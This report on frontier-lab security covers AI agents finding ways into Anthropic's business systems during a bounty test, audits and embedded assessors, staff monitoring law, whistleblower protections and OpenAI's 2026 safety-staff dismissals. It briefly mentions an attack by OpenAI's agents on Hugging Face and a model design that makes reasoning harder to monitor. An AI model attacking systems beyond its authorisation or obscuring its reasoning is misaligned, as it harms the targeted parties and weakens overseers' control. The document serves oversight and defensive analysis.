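The most discussed test of 2026 was a bounty case. On 26 October, The Washington Post described a draft report by Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a defunct US government cost-cutting body. Cathedral wrote that its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find ways to sensitive information at Anthropic, including meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. OpenAI later chose Cathedral for its security sprint. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises the Post's account and Anthropic's response.

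Anthropic confirmed the break-in. The flaws were in other companies' business software, but the information belonged to Anthropic, so this was a break-in at Anthropic rather than at a supplier. Cathedral reached a "limited set" of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems, along with business contacts and some basic user account records. Anthropic said Cathedral did not reach users' conversations, source code or model weights.

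The 12-hour figure comes from Cathedral and covers only the search that succeeded. Anthropic said the researchers had already spent several days trying and failing to break into its own software. An attacker would have needed those days too, unless they started with the suppliers.

Anthropic's statement on detection is more useful for judging its SOC. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. That is better than first learning of the intrusion from Cathedral. But "some" leaves open how much Anthropic missed, and "the same day" could mean 20 minutes or 20 hours, a difference that matters a great deal when agents need less than 12 hours to find a way in.

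Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it, and informed federal officials, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Post's story. Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of breaking the bounty's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

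Both had commercial reasons for their version, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic was about to list its shares. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's request and thought Cathedral had found a significant problem. He said connecting outside applications to company systems is hard for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

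The case shows that in October 2026 there was a route into Anthropic's business systems that did not depend on a flaw in Anthropic's own code. It provides almost no evidence about the safety of the weights, which Cathedral did not reach, or about employees who already have access. It does bear on the secrecy of Anthropic's methods, because the Slack messages that Cathedral read included discussions of advanced models. The dispute over the rules also shows why a laboratory should require testers to hand over a complete, timed record of their actions, since defenders cannot work out which steps they missed without one.

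### Who decides what an assessor may examine and publish

A laboratory's board cannot run these tests itself, and the security department that reports on them is also the one being judged. Banks and listed companies usually handle this problem with internal audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work in an AI company. A chief audit executive would propose a plan for the board to approve, and the auditors would report directly to the board. They could check access controls, logs, weight protection and incident response, as well as senior managers' decisions.

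The company can staff the function with its own employees, hire an outside firm, or combine an internal chief with outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues favour the combination, because the internal chief can control who sees the most sensitive information while outsiders add independence and skills. It also limits how many new people have access to everything. Because auditors are insiders too, the company should also log their searches.

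Internal audit is well suited to dull but important questions, such as whether the list of exceptions to the weight-access rule is complete. It is of little use to outsiders, who usually don't see the report.

Two laboratories have gone further by letting outside groups work inside the company. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had access like that of employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place in banks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ from those of ordinary testers, and from each other:

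| Assessor | Who chooses the scope | Who may publish | What the company can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The board, from the audit chief's plan | The company | Anything the law does not require it to disclose |
| Contracted testers | The company, in the contract | Usually only the company | Usually anything |
| METR at Anthropic | Probably METR to a large extent, given its broad access | METR, without an Anthropic veto | Narrow redactions |
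| Four organisations at OpenAI | OpenAI and each assessor, by agreement | Each assessor, though OpenAI can ask for a delay | Confidential information |

Nearly every detail of a security system is confidential, so a company allowed to remove "confidential information" from a report could remove much more than one limited to "narrow redactions". An assessor can reduce this problem by stating how many passages the company removed and whether any of them would change the conclusion. Rein and Kaufman's published test of OpenAI's agent monitoring shows that assessors can describe specific gaps under such conditions.

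Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish, so METR's terms are not typical of outside testing there. The embedded groups also mostly study how models behave. They are well placed to notice that someone has switched off a monitor, but they do not replace a red team that tries to steal the model weights.

METR now has people inside two direct competitors, so it could notice that both have the same weakness, which neither company could see alone. But an assessor who moved between the two could also unintentionally carry a training method from one to the other. Separate teams and a waiting period before anyone switches between them would address this. Both laboratories should also vet the assessors and log their activity as they do for their own staff with similar access.

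All these arrangements are voluntary, and a company can let an agreement lapse after an unflattering report. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Nobody has yet carried out one of these audits, so it is unclear how much they will cover, how much the auditors will publish and how much companies will redact.

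*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the best guide to what such audits could achieve. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest, AAL-1, which is the best that current practice offers, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. AAL-2, the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to private information and a review of the whole company. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at AAL-4, and neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. The first Illinois audits will therefore probably depend in part on trusting the companies under review.

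Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures, disclose their financial ties and wait a set period before taking a job at a company they have audited. Boards, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, while the public would get a redacted one. Each finding would lapse when its assumptions no longer hold, for example after the laboratory moves its weights to a new data centre. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that do such assessments and would gain business from the proposal, but the safeguards would mostly restrict those organisations.

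An audit that only reviews documents could find every policy in order at a laboratory where an analyst wrongly closes a critical alert. The auditor should therefore also see the timed results of the red-team exercises and choose a few steps to repeat without warning the SOC. Without revealing specific weaknesses, the public version of the audit could give the number of exercises, the testers' starting access, the share of steps detected and the share of repairs that passed a retest.

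## Monitoring staff without silencing them

A laboratory that adopts the measures described so far will record most of what its staff read, copy and write on company systems. Nearly all of those records will concern people who have done nothing wrong, and some of them will work differently because they are monitored. If they stop asking questions, move their conversations to personal phones or keep quiet about a danger, the monitoring may make the laboratory less safe.

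### How monitoring affects employees

Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined earlier studies of electronic monitoring at work in a meta-analysis of 70 groups of people. They found these average correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring |
|---|---|
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as working slowly on purpose | 0.09 |

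These effects are small. If a company monitored half of its staff, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 55 of every 100 monitored employees had stress above the company's median, compared with about 45 of every 100 unmonitored employees.

A larger meta-analysis by Ravid and colleagues (2023), covering 94 samples and more than 23,000 people, also found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Stress rose whatever form the monitoring took, but employees had better attitudes towards monitoring that was open and less invasive.

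Monitoring may even encourage some of the behaviour it is meant to stop. *Stripped of Agency* (Thiel and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of more than 100 American employees, in which the monitored ones were more likely to ignore instructions, damage property and steal office equipment. The survey alone can't show that monitoring caused this, because employers may monitor workplaces that already have these problems. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which about 200 people did tasks with an opportunity to cheat. The half who had been told they were under surveillance cheated more. The researchers attribute this to monitored people feeling less responsible for their own conduct, and found that fair treatment weakens the effect.

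By contrast, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) found that theft fell and revenue rose by about 7 per cent at 392 American restaurants after their owners installed software that flagged suspicious bills. The owners chose when to install the software, so this was not a randomised experiment, but it measured actual theft over many months. The software looked for a few specific tricks rather than watching everything the waiters did. A laboratory that wants a similar result should probably monitor copies of its weights closely and not monitor casual conversations among its staff.

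Research staff differ from most of the people in these studies, who often did routine work with easily counted output. An insider-risk team doesn't measure how fast a researcher types, so its monitoring may cause less stress. However, research depends on trying things that may look foolish, and people do less of that when they are watched. In a field experiment at a Chinese phone factory, Bernstein (2012) put curtains around some production lines, and output rose by 10 to 15 per cent. The workers had been hiding their own improvements from managers, and behind the curtain they could use them openly.

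Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment at an AI laboratory. A laboratory could run its own by introducing a new form of monitoring to one team at a time and comparing anonymous survey answers, the number of safety concerns raised and the amount of discussion in open channels. A fall in reported concerns after monitoring begins would be a bad sign, even if leaks fell too.

### What the law allows

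California's constitution gives people a right to privacy that applies to private companies as well as the government. Courts weigh the intrusion against the reason for it. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), a children's home hid a camera in an office to find out who was viewing pornography there at night. The state's Supreme Court agreed that the home had intruded on the privacy of the two employees who worked in the office. It rejected their claim because the home had a good reason, used the camera only after hours and never recorded them.

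Since January 2023 the California Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered employees' data. A large employer must tell staff what it collects and why, and its use of the data must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to that purpose.

Personal accounts have more protection. Section 980 of California's Labor Code generally forbids employers to ask employees to reveal their personal social media, which it defines to include text and instant messages. Employers may still ask for material they reasonably believe is relevant to a misconduct investigation, but may use it only for that investigation or related proceedings.

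In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for monitoring. Consent rarely qualifies, because an employee who fears losing their job cannot freely refuse. Employers usually rely on a "legitimate interest" instead, which they must weigh against the employee's rights. They also have to assess high-risk monitoring before it starts.

The United Kingdom has kept similar rules. In 2024 its privacy regulator ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to track the attendance of more than 2,000 employees, because the company had not shown why less intrusive methods, such as ID cards, would not work. The regulator accepts covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, such as a suspected crime.

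The leading European case on private messages is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. A company had asked Bogdan Bărbulescu, an engineer in charge of sales, to open a Yahoo Messenger account for customers' questions. It recorded his messages for about a week in 2007 and then confronted him with 45 pages of them, including intimate messages to his fiancée and his brother. The company dismissed him for personal use of its computers, which its rules forbade.

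The court found, by 11 votes to 6, that Romania's courts had failed to protect his private life. They had not established whether the company warned him that it might read the contents of his messages, or whether it could have used a less intrusive method. A ban on personal use was not enough. Under the ruling, national courts should examine the warning, the extent of the monitoring, the reasons for it, the alternatives, the consequences and the safeguards.

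European law does not always require employers to give staff a specific warning about monitoring. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights allowed a supermarket's secret filming of its cashiers for ten days, because the manager reasonably suspected serious theft and few people saw the recordings. A laboratory with evidence that someone is copying weights would have a better case for secret monitoring than one that only objects to a newspaper article.

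### Reading messages after a suspected leak

Suppose a newspaper describes the design of an unreleased model. Eighty employees had permission to open the document containing it. An angry executive asks the insider-risk team to read all eighty employees' messages from the past six months and inspect their personal phones.

The factors in *Bărbulescu* make a useful checklist even in California, where the ruling does not apply:

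| Test | What the team should be able to show |
|---|---|
| Notice | Before the leak, the company's policy said that it might read the contents of work messages during an investigation |
| Reason | The article contains details from the document, not a guess or something a colleague said in a public talk |
| Necessity | Records of who opened the document cannot answer the question by themselves |
| Proportion | The search covers as few people, days and topics as possible |
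| Consequences | The evidence is strong enough for the penalty |
| Safeguards | Someone outside the team approved the search, and the employee can reply before a decision |

The executive's request is clearly disproportionate. Eighty people's messages over 26 weeks come to 2,080 person-weeks. The access logs might show that 31 people opened the relevant version and six copied it or sent it somewhere. If investigators search only those six people's work messages from the two weeks before publication for the design's name, they cover 12 person-weeks and leave the other 74 people's messages unread.

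This narrower search could miss the leaker, who may have photographed a screen or described the design from memory. The team can widen the search if it finds nothing, but each extension needs its own reason. It may be sensible to stop if the leak exposed a product plan, but to call the FBI if a suspected foreign agent committed a theft.

A personal phone holds messages from doctors, partners and former colleagues, and an employee whose job is at stake may not feel able to refuse when a security officer investigating a leak asks to look. The security team should ask only for a specific conversation that other evidence has made relevant. The employee's lawyer, or a neutral one, could review it first and pass on only what concerns the leak.

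Investigators should also be careful about what they infer from privacy settings. Suppose 90 per cent of leakers and 40 per cent of innocent staff use disappearing messages. If one of 80 staff is the leaker, finding the setting on one person's phone raises the chance that they are the leaker from 1.25 per cent to only about 3 per cent.

### When a spy and a whistleblower look alike

An engineer who believes the company is hiding a dangerous test result may open another team's reports, save copies at night and contact an outsider through an encrypted app. A spy might do the same things, and the files and transfers that monitoring software records don't reveal the motive.

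Employees with a safety concern may also far outnumber thieves. Suppose two employees at a laboratory are stealing secrets for a competitor and 20 are collecting evidence of a danger. If the laboratory's software flags 80 per cent of each group, it will flag about ten worried employees for every thief. These numbers are invented, but any laboratory with more critics than thieves will flag more critics if its software flags both groups at the same rate.

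A sincere whistleblower can still be careless and do harm. An employee who sends a reporter a full training method to prove that it is dangerous may also be giving it to competitors who read the article. Motives are also hard to establish, since a spy who gets caught can claim to be a whistleblower. Investigators therefore have to ask what the person disclosed, to whom, and whether a safer route was open to them, rather than just whether the person is loyal.

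### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had helped to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the attack. Wang, a programme manager, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development until safety work catches up.

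The investigation reportedly began with a leak. In September The Information reported that Astra's design improved performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings that month, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of giving design details to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) says that the company found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Greenblatt.

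OpenAI said in public that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The three describe more specific reasons, which they say the company gave them in person:

| Employee | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had said wrong |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
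| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had permission to use the inbox for recruiting, and the IT department did not remove her access when she asked |

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of The Information's article. They say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree to limits on models that people cannot monitor. According to the letter, Balesni checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang once opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

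OpenAI said that its firings of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that each researcher had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An internal memo from a research leader said that the company strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

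None of this is enough to decide who is right. OpenAI has not published the rules it says the employees broke or any message that broke them, and it may have good reasons, such as a possible lawsuit or the employees' privacy. The employees' denials are just as hard to check from outside, and disappearing messages destroy evidence that could have cleared or incriminated them. A company can reasonably ban disappearing messages for work, but it needs to do so before it punishes anyone for using them.

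An independent reviewer should be able to establish some of the disputed facts easily. Mail servers usually record when an account opened a message, and an IT department keeps the requests it receives. The reviewer could use those records to check much of Wang's account quickly. OpenAI's policy at the time and Korbak's emails to METR would help the reviewer check Korbak's account.

The contacts were not obviously improper. OpenAI had let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack, so some sensitive information was supposed to reach those organisations. Korbak and colleagues say the company was still writing its policies during the investigation, so an employee could honestly misjudge the limits. They asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. A usable rule would name the approved contacts, the subjects they may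 discuss and the system they must use.

The letter also says that the dismissals made other employees afraid to speak. The claim comes from people with a stake in the dispute, and no survey supports it. It is still plausible, because staff who don't know what their colleagues did wrong cannot tell which conversations are safe.

Outsiders mostly criticised OpenAI. A campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) accused Sam Altman of calling for slower AI development while allegedly firing the people hired to keep the public safe. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin reports that they asked 11 groups of questions, including what the three had shared and with whom, and wanted answers by 13 November. METR declined to comment.

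The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers" who had shared information with an outside group. The three instead describe themselves as employees who were doing assigned work and disclosed nothing confidential. The distinction matters legally because whistleblower laws protect particular disclosures, not safety researchers in general.

The three had feared OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR. It didn't, and METR became one of its embedded assessors in November, but this is weak evidence of how freely OpenAI's own staff now talk to METR.

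### Earlier disputes over speaking out

OpenAI employees had reasons for suspicion before 2026. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing staff had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign. After the press coverage, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms.

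That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected to confidentiality agreements that prevented them from voicing concerns. A month later, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from going to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures.

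OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. The case is relevant to insider-threat work because the dispute was partly about security. The official reason was a leak. About six months earlier, Aschenbrenner had shared a document with three outside researchers, and he described it as harmless brainstorming. He had also sent board members a memo criticising OpenAI's protection against theft by foreign states. By his account, which *OpenAI 8: The Right to Warn* discusses, the company told him that the memo was why it had fired him rather than only warning him. An OpenAI spokesperson later told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

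Whichever account is right, the case shows how an insider-risk investigation can undermine its own purpose. If staff believe that a memo about weak security could turn a minor breach into a dismissal, they will be slower to report weak security, and the team will lose warnings that software can't replace.

Retaliation is difficult to prove in any of these cases. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation, and that the remaining employees can see this. The timing doesn't prove it either, since an employee who raises a concern may also have broken a rule. A laboratory can protect both itself and its staff by having someone independent examine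 every dismissal that closely follows a safety complaint.

### What whistleblower laws cover

California's SB 53 was partly a response to these disputes. Since January 2026 it has barred developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting certain dangers, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This helps employees, who have difficulty proving retaliation because the company holds most of the records.

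SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting process and to send anyone who files a report monthly updates on what has happened to it. The company must tell its officers and directors about reports at least every three months, except for officers accused of wrongdoing.

Its protection is narrower than the word "whistleblower" suggests, and other laws fill only some of the gaps:

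| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or certain colleagues who can investigate |
| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | A suspected violation of law | A public authority, a manager or a colleague who can investigate |
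| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, applicants and former staff | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act since August 2026 | The company, an authority and, under strict conditions, the public |
| UK whistleblowing law | Employees and many contractors | Among other things, a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no law is broken | The employer, a regulator and, under strict conditions, others |

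SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Its whistleblower protections may not cover an ordinary software engineer who notices such a danger, because assessing it is not part of their job. They also exclude contractors. General whistleblower law would help the engineer only if the danger involved a suspected violation of the law, and Sayidali and colleagues note that the signatories of the 2024 letter feared risks that were not yet illegal.

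Neither California law gives general protection for talking to a reporter or an outside safety group. If Korbak had warned METR of a danger, SB 53 itself would probably not have protected that conversation, though it could have protected the same warning to his manager.

A detailed safety framework gives employees more to report. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, so an employee with a safety role can report a failure to do so. If the framework requires two-party authorisation for every copy of the weights, a copy made without it is a clear breach. Under a vaguer commitment such as "appropriate security", the employee has to argue about what is appropriate while risking their job.

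Federal trade-secret law gives immunity to someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. An employee who sends an internal document to a lawyer may therefore trigger a data loss prevention alert by doing something the law allows. An investigator who receives such an alert should get legal advice before opening the message or questioning the employee.

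### Who should be exempt from monitoring

One way to protect whistleblowers is to exempt some people or conversations from monitoring. Each exemption also gives a thief somewhere to hide, so a narrower rule often works better:

| Proposed exemption | Security case against it | Narrower rule |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to lawyers, doctors and regulators | A thief can label any file "for my lawyer" | Record the size and destination, but let only an outside lawyer approve opening the contents |
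| The whistleblowing channel | It could carry a secret method out of the company | Take the first report without attachments, then let a vetted recipient examine the documents on site |
| Safety researchers' contacts with outside assessors | Frequent, detailed exchanges make a leak look normal | Give both sides a shared workspace that logs files, with written rules on subjects |
| Personal phones | A private chat or a photograph leaves nothing in company logs | Keep phones out of the most sensitive rooms, and ask only for conversations relevant to a specific case |
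| Anyone who has reported a danger | A thief could file a report to avoid scrutiny | Keep the automatic theft alerts running, but require outside approval to read the person's messages |

If outside approval is required only for searching the messages of people who have reported a danger, an investigator who is told to get approval will know that the person has filed a report. The laboratory can avoid this by sending every request to read message contents to the same outside reviewer, though the reviewer will then have more requests to read and must be reachable at night.

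### Testing the limits on investigators

A stalker, a political enemy or a vengeful manager would want the access to staff records that investigators have. Laboratories should therefore test the limits on their investigators much as they test the controls on model weights.

A monitoring policy should first state the purposes for which searches are allowed. It might allow searches for theft, sabotage, harmful leaks and misuse of models, and forbid searches to identify an anonymous whistleblower, measure performance or follow someone's political activity. A lawyer can test the policy by checking which of the past year's searches it would have allowed. A purpose as broad as "protecting the company's interests" would have allowed all of them, so it limits nothing. Investigators who find evidence of one offence while looking for another can keep it, but should need new approval to search for more.

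Only a few named people should be able to search the contents of staff messages. An auditor can check this by counting the accounts that have this permission, including administrators' accounts, and trying a search from an account that shouldn't have it. A SOC analyst dealing with an intrusion at 3 a.m. needs quick access to logins, devices and transfers, but can usually stop the intrusion without reading anyone's conversations, so emergency access can exclude message contents.

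A second approver can prevent improper searches only if they are willing to refuse requests. A refusal rate of zero could mean that every request was good or that nobody reads them. The lab can learn more by submitting test requests with an obvious fault, such as one for six months of messages because an employee "has a bad attitude". If the approver agrees, the approval rule is not being enforced. The approver should not report to the head of security, or to an executive whom the employee being investigated has criticised.

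The lab should log investigators' own searches in a store they cannot edit, and someone outside the team has to review the logs. Random checks will probably miss a single improper search, so the reviewer should always check searches on an investigator's own manager, former partner or known critic. Leaving some searches out of the log to keep a sensitive case secret would also hide abuse, so it is better to log them and restrict who can read those entries.

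A reporting channel has to work from a personal device and outside the company's network. A web form that employees open on a monitored laptop is not anonymous, because the laptop may record the page, the time and perhaps the text. The laboratory can test its channel by asking a volunteer to file a false report and having its detection engineers try to identify the volunteer from the logs. At most companies, the first test would probably expose the volunteer. The outside firm that runs the channel also becomes a target for spies, since it collects descriptions of the laboratory's worst weaknesses, and it needs security strong enough for that threat.

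Outside review is most valuable when the security team investigates someone who has criticised security or the company's leaders. Independent directors can hire a law firm for those cases, as they would for a case against an executive. Waiting for a review could give a real thief more time, so the team should be able to suspend access immediately, but any dismissal should wait until the review is done. In a case like OpenAI's, the employees would lose their access to Astra that afternoon but keep their jobs and pay until the reviewer had read the messages and the policy.

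An accused person can appeal only if they know the accusation. The company should put it in writing, say which rule it thinks the person broke and when, and let them respond to someone who did not make the original decision. Security staff who worry about teaching a spy how the detection works can usually describe the act without revealing how they detected it. For example, they can tell an engineer that the company believes the engineer sent a particular document to a particular person on 3 September. If the FBI is still investigating, the explanation may have to wait, but a lawyer should set a date for reviewing the delay so that it does not become permanent.
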